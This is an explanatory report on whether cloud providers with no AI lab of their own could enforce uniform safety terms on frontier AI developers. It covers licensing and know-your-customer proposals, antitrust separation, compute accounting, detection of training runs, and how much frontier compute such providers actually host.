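# Neutral cloud providers as enforcers of uniform safety terms for AI developers

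## What is the proposal, and where does it come from?

Cloud companies rent out computing power ("compute"), storage and networks from large data centres. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, generally rent the machines they use to train and run their models, because one training run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. A data centre's owner can turn a developer away or attach conditions to the rental, and since 2023 companies and researchers have proposed that governments use this position to enforce rules on AI. A further idea is that cloud companies with no AI lab of their own would suit the job best, because they would have no favourite among the developers they supervise.

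### The layers and the companies

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes the AI industry as a stack of four layers. Chips are at the bottom. The cloud comes next and consists of the servers and network connections that hold data and run programs. Developers use the cloud to train the third layer, models, which are the statistical systems that most people mean by "AI." The top layer is applications, the products that the public uses, such as ChatGPT. When one of the two scholars asked ChatGPT for a joke about AI, the request went to a model, GPT-4, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Azure in turn used chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

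Few companies control the lower layers. Ramzanali (2025), in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, put Amazon's share of cloud revenue at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Those figures cover all cloud customers, so they are only a rough guide to who supplies AI developers.

A compute provider is any firm that operates data centres full of AI chips and lets others, or its own divisions, use them. Hyperscalers are the few very large general clouds, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that mainly rent out AI chips. Ownership matters more than size here. An integrated cloud is a compute provider whose owner also develops frontier models; Alphabet, for instance, owns both Google Cloud and the Gemini models. An unaffiliated cloud does not own, belong to or hold a large stake in a frontier lab. Private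 compute is capacity that a developer owns or controls and uses itself, without a cloud contract, such as the AI data centres Meta builds for its own use.

Real companies don't fit neatly into these categories. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a policy blueprint from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes the ties between cloud providers and AI developers as of September 2025. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Alphabet owned about 14% of Anthropic while building Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's models. A hyperscaler with a stake that large is plainly not unaffiliated, even leaving aside the models it builds in-house. The neoclouds have ties too. OpenAI is both an investor in CoreWeave and a customer of it, so CoreWeave is less neutral than the label "unaffiliated" suggests. Stargate, a data-centre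 venture whose investors include Oracle and OpenAI, planned to serve only OpenAI, so it sits somewhere between a cloud and private compute.

### Two claims about ownership

Cloud contracts already contain an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses and gives the provider the right to suspend service. The safety terms discussed here go further and make access to compute depend on the developer's own conduct. A developer might have to prove who it is, protect its models from theft, report large training runs, test a model before release or let in outside auditors.

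The neutral-cloud hypothesis combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a cloud provider unaffiliated with any AI lab could impose the same safety terms on every developer. The second is that a cloud provider with its own lab relaxes such terms for that lab.

The argument that a neutral cloud makes the better enforcer depends on two claims: that unaffiliated clouds can and would hold every developer to the same terms, and that integrated clouds go easy on their own labs. Either could be true without the other. If integrated clouds also held every developer to the same terms, ownership would make no difference, and a government could simply give the duty to whoever runs the data centre. If integrated clouds do favour their own labs, but unaffiliated clouds are unable or unwilling to be strict with anyone, separating clouds from labs would end the favouritism but leave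 no one enforcing the terms.

An unaffiliated cloud may also lack the leverage or the incentive to impose strict safety terms. It has no lab to protect, but it could lose revenue if a developer that dislikes its terms moves to a laxer rival. In May 2025, by Ramzanali's figures, CoreWeave's market value was about a fortieth of a hyperscaler's, and its customers included Microsoft, OpenAI and Alphabet. It is not obvious whether CoreWeave or customers of that size would set the terms. Neutrality gives a cloud a reason to treat its customers alike, but no particular reason to be strict with them. That reason would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from law.

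### The cloud as a checkpoint

One of the early calls to make clouds help enforce AI rules came from Microsoft, which is a little awkward for the hypothesis because Microsoft is an integrated cloud provider, not a neutral one. Its blueprint *Governing AI* (May 2023) proposed two kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train or deploy a "highly capable" model. To get it, the developer would give advance notice of large training runs, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have both its own staff and outside experts test it before release. The data centre operator would need the other, and would have to satisfy a regulator about its cybersecurity, physical security, safety architecture and possibly its compliance with export controls. Microsoft reasoned that such models need enormous and highly specialised facilities, so the facilities are a good place to check whether developers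 obey the rules.

Microsoft borrowed the details from banking. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to verify who its customers are, judge how risky they are and watch their transactions for suspicious activity. Microsoft extended this to "KY3C", short for know your cloud, your customer and your content. The content part concerns labels on AI-generated images and sound, and has little to do with data centres. A developer would "know the cloud" by using only licensed data centres. In sensitive cases, the data centre operator would have to know who was using the model, and it might have to report to the regulator any use of compute big enough to look like a large training run. Where an AI system controlled something like a power grid, the operator would also need to be able to step in if the system's own safety brake failed.

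To decide which models are covered, Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold, a number of computing operations above which the duties apply. It wanted to replace the threshold before long with a test of what a model can do, since better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

The licence conditions do not cover ownership, so a developer could build its own cloud and get a licence for it if it met the technical standards. The blueprint describes a supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, that Microsoft had built exclusively for OpenAI. Had the plan become law, Microsoft would have held the licence for that site and might have had to report the training runs of a lab in which it was a leading investor. For high-risk systems, Microsoft promised that red teams, the experts who attack a system before release, would be independent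 of the people building it. It did not propose the same independence for data centres.

It is hard to say how much this weakens the leniency claim. A company determined to shield its partner would be unlikely to volunteer to report on it. But a licence that a very large company can easily obtain may keep smaller rivals out, a drawback that Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge for screening duties at this level. The offer also committed Microsoft to very little until a legislature took it up.

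Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, credited Microsoft and other researchers with the idea and developed it into a scheme for the US government. The government would set a compute threshold and update it periodically. Providers could apply the threshold using data they already hold, because they bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into a count of operations using the chip's speed. They would verify the identity of customers who use large amounts of compute, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile defined by the government. The government could also require them to deny service to particular customers. The scheme's attraction over export controls is that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, even though a chip can't be recalled once it has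 been exported.

Two details of the scheme bear on ownership. The threshold works only if providers cooperate to stop customers from evading it. Antitrust law could be an obstacle to this, so Egan and Heim wanted official guidance on how much information providers may share with one another under US law. They also defined "compute provider" broadly enough to include companies that use their own machines, and thought it might be desirable for large technology firms to monitor and keep records of their internal use. An integrated cloud would then be checking its own lab, which is where trouble would be expected if the leniency claim is right. Egan and Heim left the matter for further research. To the extent that they proposed a remedy, it was to include such firms in the scheme without changing their ownership.

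In both plans, the government writes the rules. Cloud companies protect the models on their machines, keep records, check what customers report and, if told to, cut customers off. Neither plan has them decide what makes an AI developer responsible. The term "neutral enforcer" can also describe a cloud company that chooses to write safety terms into its contracts, but that company would have far more discretion.

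### Separation as a remedy for monopoly

The demand that cloud companies give up their AI businesses has a different origin. It comes from the revival of American antitrust thinking, and it began with shops and search engines. Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, argued for bringing back structural separation, a rule that forbids one company from owning two linked lines of business. Khan's concern was that a company selling its own products on a platform it runs competes with its customers while controlling what they need to compete. Spotify complained in 2016 that Apple had blocked its app from the App Store while promoting Apple's own music service. Competition authorities in Europe and India found that Google ranked its own services above those of rivals. Khan also observed that a dominant platform already acts as a kind of regulator because it sets the rules for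 everyone who trades on it. An integrated cloud company enforcing safety terms would be in much the same position, and its own AI business would be among the firms it regulated.

Khan's 2019 article gave six reasons for separation, none of them AI safety. Separation removes conflicts of interest and stops a firm from using protected profits in one market to fund its entry into another. It can also make a system more resilient, preserve diversity (Khan had the media in mind), keep power from becoming too concentrated and give officials a rule they can administer. The point about conflicts of interest applies to safety terms almost unchanged. So does the point about administration, since it is easier to find out whether a company owns a lab than whether it has quietly excused that lab from an audit. The worry about concentrated power is less helpful to the hypothesis, because a cloud that could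 set conditions for every AI developer, and switch off those that refused, would be very powerful even if it had never trained a model.

Narechania and Sitaraman applied this thinking to AI and proposed separating the cloud from the layers above it. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railroads from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake, so that a railroad could not favour its own freight. They left open whether to split chips from the cloud as well, because combining them may have technical benefits. Since an independent cloud provider could still pick its customers and overcharge the ones it dislikes, they paired separation with a neutrality duty, a legal duty to serve all lawful customers and to treat similar customers alike. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, has made similar proposals. Its *Engineering the Cloud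 Commons* called for governments to regulate the cloud as a utility, and its *Taming the Hyperscalers*, written for a European audience, called for a move towards full ownership separation, or at least functional separation, of the cloud businesses from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Narechania and Sitaraman want cloud computing to be a utility, open to all kinds of uses, as electricity is. Supporters of safety terms should be somewhat wary of this model, because an electricity company does not ask for a factory's test results before connecting it. A cloud provider that enforces safety terms can be as impartial as a utility, but it must sometimes refuse customers.

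The evidence behind the separation argument is also commercial. Ramzanali cites an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer agency, into the partnerships between hyperscalers and AI labs. Cloud companies gave better prices to the AI firms they had invested in, and one of them put a startup behind a large AI partner in the queue for scarce chips. It is reasonable to start by inferring from this commercial favouritism that hyperscalers would also relax safety terms for their partners. The motive may well be weaker, though, because a cloud company that allows a dangerous model from its own lab will share the blame.

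### The Vanderbilt draft bill

Ramzanali drafted a federal bill to require separation. It distinguishes three kinds of cloud service. Infrastructure services rent out processors, storage and networks. Platform services add tools that customers use to build and run their own programs. Software services are finished programs, such as email in a web browser. Starting twelve months after it became law, the bill would bar any company that provides infrastructure or platform services from also providing AI models, AI applications or software services. It groups infrastructure and platform services together because companies market them together and Ramzanali thinks separating them is infeasible. The bill does not cover private compute.

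Under the bill, a company controls another once it has 25% of the shares, profits, assets or board seats. The ban also covers any "beneficial interest", which the bill defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Alphabet's 14% stake in Anthropic would fall below the 25% threshold but might still break the law, since the FTC found that information sharing was a feature of such partnerships. A further clause forbids anyone to work for both sides at once as a director, officer, employee or contractor. Ramzanali intends this to stop competitive information from passing between a cloud provider and its former parent. It would also remove one obvious way for a lab to ask old colleagues for a favour over safety terms.

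The bill bars a cloud company from owning any business that uses an AI model, with an exception for models that only help run the cloud itself. Amazon would have to part with Amazon Web Services because of its retail business, even if it had never invested in Anthropic. This is broader than necessary for safety terms alone, since a much narrower law could remove a cloud company's stake in frontier labs.

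The bill also has a customer-identification clause, where the separation plan differs from the safety plans. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would make infrastructure clouds verify the identity of their foreign customers and report on the training of large AI models. Section 203 of the draft would order the department to finalise the rule within 90 days, keeping the identity checks and deleting the provisions on large models. Ramzanali notes that civil society groups had criticised the training reports as impractical to administer and as a response to unproven risks. Cloud providers under this law would have no lab of their own to favour over its competitors. But the bill would not make them enforcers of AI safety, or even require them to report large training runs, as Microsoft had suggested two years earlier.

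Narechania and Sitaraman come closer to combining the two ideas. In discussing bad actors, they suggest that regulators look for bottlenecks through which every user of AI must pass. If the law held cloud or model companies liable for what their customers do, those companies would have to screen them, and a licence requirement at the cloud or model layer could allow access only to trained users. But these measures apply to people who use AI, while safety terms would bind the people who develop it. The screening also doesn't require a neutral cloud provider, since a provider that also develops AI could do it too.

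The combination would be easy to draft. Congress could take the Vanderbilt bill and strike the instruction to delete the training provisions, which would leave separated clouds that also report large training runs. The identity checks would still apply only to foreign customers. An American lab could rent as many chips as it liked without proving who owned it, and the bill would not require its cloud provider to ask whether the lab had tested the model, protected it from theft or allowed an audit.

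## What can a compute provider see, demand and switch off?

A cloud provider can enforce a safety term only if it can find out when a developer has broken it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers can find out and how they could respond. It draws on providers' privacy policies, research on data centres and six interviews with commercial providers, and groups the providers' role into four capacities: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

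Securing means protecting models and data from theft and attack. Providers already guard their buildings, update the hardware's built-in software, separate one customer's machines from another's and run firewalls. Customers are responsible for the rest, including who on their staff can log in. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could feasibly protect against "low-end threats" in a supporting role, because the usual measures stop opportunists but not government-backed hackers. Providers could strengthen protection at sites able to train frontier models, and governments could require it, but this would not make up for a developer's carelessness with its own passwords.

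Record keeping is easier, since providers already need records to bill customers. They hold names and payment details, the hardware each customer ordered and the hours of use, and many also log power draw and traffic between machines. The main improvement they could make is to all keep the same records for the same length of time, so that investigators can trace a model to its developer after an accident. Heim and colleagues rated this "highly feasible". Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agreed that billing records are usable now, but noted that each provider holds only its own.

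To verify, a provider actively checks whether what a customer says about itself is true. Heim and colleagues divided this work into four tasks. They thought providers could probably verify identity and recognise very large training jobs, and could certainly estimate the amount of computation. Providers cannot currently do the fourth task, checking which code or data a customer used, without reading that code or data.

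Providers enforce terms by restricting access. They routinely close accounts, which Heim and colleagues also rated highly feasible. Blocking one particular model is much harder, because the provider would have to look inside a customer's software to recognise it.

### Checking identity

A provider can ignore nearly all its accounts and closely check the identity of the very few customers who order tens of thousands of linked AI chips. It matches each of these accounts to a legal entity, using bank details, tax numbers, identity documents and login locations. It then looks for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the customer, and compares both names with official lists of restricted parties. If doubts remain, it can commission an intelligence report, as banks do for risky clients. After these checks, it monitors the customer's use. Ansari describes a version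 in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and receives a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold.

Providers gather most of this information for billing and fraud prevention. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that no US law required providers to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI compute. Customers can also falsify much of the information. This is a bigger problem with ordinary accounts than with frontier developers, which are mostly large companies and would have to maintain a false identity throughout a very expensive contract.

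Ansari rated identity checks "near-term", one level below billing records. The checks need no new technology, but a customer refused by one provider can apply to another, which may never learn of the refusal.

### Counting operations

Egan and Heim based their threshold on converting chip-hours into operations, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simplest form requires four numbers: how many chips the customer has, how fast each can work, what share of that speed the customer achieves (the utilisation) and how long the chips run.

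Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the job achieves 40% of that. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

Ansari lists two legal thresholds for comparison. The 2023 US executive order on AI, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The run in the example is about three times the US threshold, and would pass the EU threshold on the third day and the US threshold on the twenty-ninth.

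The provider knows the number and model of the chips and the hours from billing, and can look up the chips' speed. Customers pay for idle chips too, so the provider doesn't need to know utilisation for billing and must either assume a typical figure or measure it. In this example, utilisation would have to fall below 13% for the total to stay under 10^26, so the assumption hardly matters. Closer to the threshold, a small error could determine whether the developer has to report. With 30,000 chips, the same calculation gives 9.3 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation and 1.05 × 10^26 at 45%.

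The chips' speed is also uncertain, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers and the bill doesn't record which precision the customer chose. Estimates of this kind are therefore rough. Heim and colleagues give 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation as an example of how to reach 10^26 operations, but those inputs come to about 1.6 × 10^26 if each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second.

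A provider can estimate a customer's computation more accurately by measuring chip use than by relying on billing data. Chips contain counters that track how busy they are, and the flow of data to and from memory gives another estimate. Heim and colleagues call this the empirical method and the billing-based approach the theoretical method. The result is still only an upper limit for any single model, because the customer may have trained several small models on the same chips or served a finished one to the public. Tamper-resistant meters inside the chip would give a regulator more reliable measurements. Ansari classes them as "requires R&D" and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have them.

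### Telling training from other work

A total becomes more useful once the provider knows what the chips were doing. Frontier training has a recognisable shape: a huge number of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. Heim and colleagues set out a procedure for recognising it, known as workload classification:

1. The provider lists the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model.
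2. It runs or simulates different jobs on them and records the power use, network traffic and chip activity of each.
3. It uses these records to set thresholds or to train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types.
4. It asks each customer on such hardware to declare the purpose of the job, compares the declaration with the classifier's result and follows up any mismatch.

The best result they could cite at the time for AI jobs was 95% accuracy. They doubted it would hold in a working data centre, because researchers had mostly generated the jobs themselves on a narrow range of hardware. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

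Detection accuracy has since improved. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they read nine built-in counters, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, none of which exposes the customer's code, data or model. Their classifier distinguished training from other jobs with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other jobs as training, which would be a nuisance across a whole cloud but is manageable if the provider checks only its largest customers.

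Customers can try to disguise or divide their work, though this usually makes it less efficient. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier and the disguises in turn, and accuracy on the hardest cases ranged from 43% to 87%. Two months earlier, Ansari had found that this sort of adversarial test was missing. But the largest set-up had eight chips, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The results make it plausible that a provider could recognise an undisguised frontier run, but they are much weaker evidence that it could recognise one disguised by a determined and well-funded developer.

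All this assumes that the provider wants to know what the developer is doing. Heim and colleagues warned that when the provider and the developer are the same firm, or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggested outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, for developers that run their own data centres, direct inspection.

Power use could also be measured with a meter that the provider doesn't control. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to the power supply of a single chip and distinguished training, inference (the running of a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. An inspector could hardly do that for every chip in a data centre. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead analysed the power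 entering the whole facility. During training, chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls regularly. Their method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a full day, it still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective of eight disguises. In small-scale training, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed, or increased it further.

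Kimpson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated power data, and other workloads with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms. If the method works in real facilities, it weakens one argument for neutral clouds, because a regulator with its own meter at an integrated cloud's site would not have to rely on the owner's word that no large training run was under way.

### Adding up divided runs

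A developer could also spread one run over several accounts or providers, so that no part reaches the threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, proposes a way to detect this. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that all of them verify customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The reports could use customer codes instead of names.

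Seferis and Fist's method first screens single jobs by total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. If the law sets the threshold at 10^26 total operations, they suggest screening from 10^24, so that fragments of a larger run show up. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only some of them counts as possible training. The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, whether they run one after another or at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined total operations or operations per second are too high, someone inspects the customer. The limit on combined operations per second catches developers who stay under the total by working in stages. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that training a frontier model without exceeding it would take three years or more.

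They accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real training runs, which is reasonable when there are only a handful of customers to inspect. They also argue that a customer trying to disguise a job can add activity to it but can't remove the computation that training requires. They admit that the method would fail in one case, when a frontier model is trained in separate parts that exchange almost no data. The experiments in low-communication training that they discuss used only 32 chips, so they consider this a future risk and recommend that governments monitor it.

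The "likely feasible" in the paper's title is fair, because the paper argues from assumptions and reports no trial on real customers' jobs. It takes its account of what providers can measure from *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Fist also co-wrote, so the two studies support each other less than independent studies would. The assumption about shared reports is the hardest to meet, because detecting divided runs requires reports from every large provider, whoever owns it. Unaffiliated clouds could pool everything they know and still miss the part of a run that took place at Google or Microsoft.

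### What encryption hides

Providers can see much of the activity around a job but very little of its content. Customers can encrypt their data in storage and on the network. Providers also promise in their contracts not to open customer data without permission, except where necessary to keep the service running or obey the law. Some customers rent "bare metal", whole machines on which they install and manage all the software. Rahman and Tajdari assume that cloud customers do not control the operating system their programs run on, but bare-metal customers do. Their provider would have to rely more on billing, power and network records.

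Confidential computing goes further by processing code and data in a sealed area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't read. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel. It is very useful to developers worried about theft, but a provider that sells it has chosen to see less of what its customers run.

The same technology could let a developer prove selected facts. The hardware can produce a signed statement of which program it loaded, and the provider or a regulator can compare that with the program the developer agreed to run. In principle, a developer could prove that it had run a particular safety test, and what the result was, without handing over the model. Heim and colleagues thought this promising but found that nobody had fully validated it in commercial use. Even with proof that a test had run,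 someone would still have to judge whether it was a good test.

### Which terms can a provider check?

These limits divide the possible safety terms according to the evidence a provider would have for each.

| Evidence available to the provider | Safety terms |
|---|---|
| Its own records and equipment | Identity and ownership of the customer; source of payment; number of chips and hours of use; approximate number of operations; physical and network security of the site |
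| A document from someone else | Licence to develop large models; certificate from a safety or security auditor; proof that the developer has filed a safety report or given notice of a training run |
| None, without access to code, data or model | Quality of the developer's testing; kind of data used in training; behaviour of the finished model |

The bottom row covers most of what people mean by AI safety. The 2023 executive order, for example, asked developers to report the computation used in training, any use of biological sequence data and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the order specified no way to verify these reports. A provider could have checked the computation, but not the use of biological data or the test results.

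Requiring the documents in the middle row is a way around the problem. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse access until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run. The provider needs no expertise in AI for this, because it only has to confirm that the document is genuine and current and covers the right company and training run. Such terms are also easy to apply equally, because a developer either has the document or doesn't, and if a provider waived the requirement for its own lab, the document would be obviously missing from its files.

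The weakness is that the provider relies on the auditor's judgement without checking it. If auditors issue certificates too freely, even an impartial provider will admit unsafe developers. For these terms, the auditor's independence from the developer matters at least as much as the provider's.

A provider may still include a contract term that it can't check. For example, a developer could promise to test its models properly, and the provider could act if a regulator, a journalist or a former employee later showed that the developer had broken the promise. But the provider could enforce such a term only after a breach, and only if somebody else found out about it.

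### Models in use

Computation used for inference matters more than it used to, because a model can often solve harder problems by spending longer on them or making many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none attaches any duty to computation used for inference. A developer could satisfy every training rule and then greatly increase what the model can do by running it on more chips.

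Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that 15 have a commercial basis today. Companies already count the words a model processes, identify callers, filter answers, limit the rate of requests and suspend users. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as sellers of access to models. They see each request because they run the software that answers it. A cloud that only rents out chips doesn't run that software and would have few of these tools, so an integrated cloud may well see more than a neutral one.

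Ansari estimates that confidential inference, which would let an outsider confirm which model produced an answer, is two or three years from general use. The major companies sell the underlying hardware features in some form or could adapt them, but do not offer them through their ordinary model services. Ansari also rated each of the 20 mechanisms against different adversaries, and found none adequate against a state that runs the models itself.

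Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction between hosted models and rented hardware. Where the cloud hosts the model, software could scan for signs of serious misuse, such as work on pathogens, and keep only the relevant records for inspection. Where customers run their own models on rented chips, scanning might need advances in confidential computing, and even then it might be illegal or too expensive. The provider could look for unusual surges in computation instead, but it is unclear whether dangerous work would stand out from legitimate heavy use. Goemans and colleagues think combining signals is the most promising approach, for instance by looking for customers whose activity shows a surge and triggers a content warning, with no known reason for either.

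They conclude that nobody has yet studied in depth whether monitoring at the cloud is commercially, technically and legally feasible. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which is part of an integrated cloud company. It therefore has an obvious interest in how much monitoring the law requires, but it is also well placed to know how hard that monitoring would be. At present the case for using the cloud as a checkpoint is considerably stronger for training than for inference.

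### From a query to termination

A provider that finds a problem has several options short of cutting the customer off. It can start by asking the developer to explain a job that doesn't match its declaration, as a bank does when a payment looks odd. If a document is missing, the provider can hold back new machines until it arrives. It can also reduce the number of chips, slow the customer's access or stop the job in question while leaving the rest of the account alone. Heim and colleagues also mention fines, which the contract would have to allow. The more severe options are to suspend the whole account, report to the authorities or terminate the contract.

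Companies that sell access to models already publish graduated responses like these. Anthropic's policy, as Ansari describes it, runs from slowing a user's access to suspending and then terminating it. Clouds have the same physical power over customers who rent their chips, but using it can do more damage. Pausing the run in the earlier example for one day would idle 100,000 chips, a loss of 2.4 million chip-hours, and the developer would want to know who would pay for that time. Suspending a customer that serves a popular model would also cut off everyone who uses it. A provider therefore has good reason to ask questions first and to want clear legal backing before it does anything more.

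That legal backing was limited even under the 2023 order. Heim and colleagues found that the order and the rules proposed under it would have let the government make providers restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. But they found no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might cause harm later, and the existing powers did not cover risks from models developed domestically. Without a law that covers these cases, a provider has to rely on its contract.

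A developer whose service is terminated loses access to the provider's machines, but it can carry on if it has kept a copy of its model and can find enough chips elsewhere.

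## How much frontier AI would a neutral layer reach?

A developer that loses one supplier needs chips from another, and most of the world's AI chips belong to a few companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Oracle is the only one of the five without a major AI lab. It owns just over 1 million H100 equivalents, by the Epoch figures that longform.social reproduces, or about 5% of the total. (An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, the usual unit for comparing fleets of different chips.)

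### Where the leading labs run their models

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|
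| OpenAI | 1.74 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Amazon and Google; in 2026 also Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Meta | 1.00 | Meta |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | SpaceX |

The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, just under 40% of the 16 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates were running worldwide. The lab figures are rough, and the range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

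OpenAI and Anthropic account for just under half of the five labs' compute, and they rent nearly all of it. Some of this capacity is "cloud" only in a loose sense. Amazon supplies Anthropic from a campus in Indiana with roughly 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats Anthropic as the campus's only large user. Google divides its machine-learning compute about equally between Google Cloud and its other work. DeepMind uses perhaps 46% of that compute, including what Google Cloud uses to serve Gemini models to businesses. Meta signed contracts in 2025 with CoreWeave ($14.2 billion), Google ($10 billion), Nebius ($3 billion) and reportedly Oracle ($20 billion), but Epoch AI doubts that much of this capacity was running by the end of the year. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, now also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

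Microsoft and Amazon also have labs, which they run on their own clouds. Epoch AI considers these labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's, and presumes they use much less compute.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts all Chinese owners in one category, so it doesn't show how much computing power each one has. In its data, they together held just over 5% of the leading AI chips' computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and runs one of China's largest clouds, so China also has developers that are integrated with cloud providers. Chinese developers can also rent from clouds abroad, and a neutral layer outside China would reach only the work they run there.

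These estimates imply that clouds without labs could have supervised at most about 30% of the five labs' compute in 2025. Anthropic's suppliers that year, Amazon and Google, both build models and own part of Anthropic. DeepMind and xAI used their parents' or their own machines. That leaves OpenAI's compute and the little that Meta rented, which together make up the 30%. The true share must have been well below that, since Microsoft was one of OpenAI's main suppliers.

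Anthropic's newer contracts would add little to a neutral layer's reach. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) counted at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases. At least $389.9 billion of that, about 82%, will go to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft, which all develop their own models. Two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, are among the suppliers that share the rest.

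### Which clouds are neutral?

Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda, Nscale and Fluidstack, a data centre developer and operator, all look unaffiliated. But a cloud can have a stake in a lab's success without owning any of it, so a strict test of neutrality has to cover links in both directions. A cloud would fail if a lab owns shares in it or invests alongside it, if one of its shareholders is a chipmaker that also invests in labs, or if a company with its own lab guarantees its income or debts.

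CoreWeave doesn't count as neutral because OpenAI is a shareholder. Nvidia is also a shareholder, and in September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell elsewhere, under a $6.3 billion order that runs until 2032. Oracle doesn't qualify because it invested with OpenAI in Stargate. Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda and Nscale have all raised money from Nvidia, which has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Fluidstack doesn't qualify because of a guarantee from Google. Lenders have put up about $15.2 billion for five data centres that Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying, according to Epoch AI.

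So none of the seven passes. The chipmaker rule is the most debatable part of the test, and without it Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda and Nscale would probably pass. Nvidia sells to nearly every lab and profits when they all buy more chips, so it has a motive to want lax terms for everyone but much less reason to favour one customer. Google is the exception, because its chips compete with Nvidia's. An enforcer with Nvidia as a shareholder might therefore be even-handed but too lenient, which is a different problem from the favouritism that neutrality is supposed to prevent.

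The neoclouds' small size is a harder problem. CoreWeave, the largest, has 850 megawatts of active capacity by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI alone was using 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. The four that might pass a looser test are even smaller. Neoclouds also rent capacity to Microsoft, which rents it to its own customers. The neocloud's contract is then with Microsoft, so any safety terms in it would bind the developer only if Microsoft passed them on.

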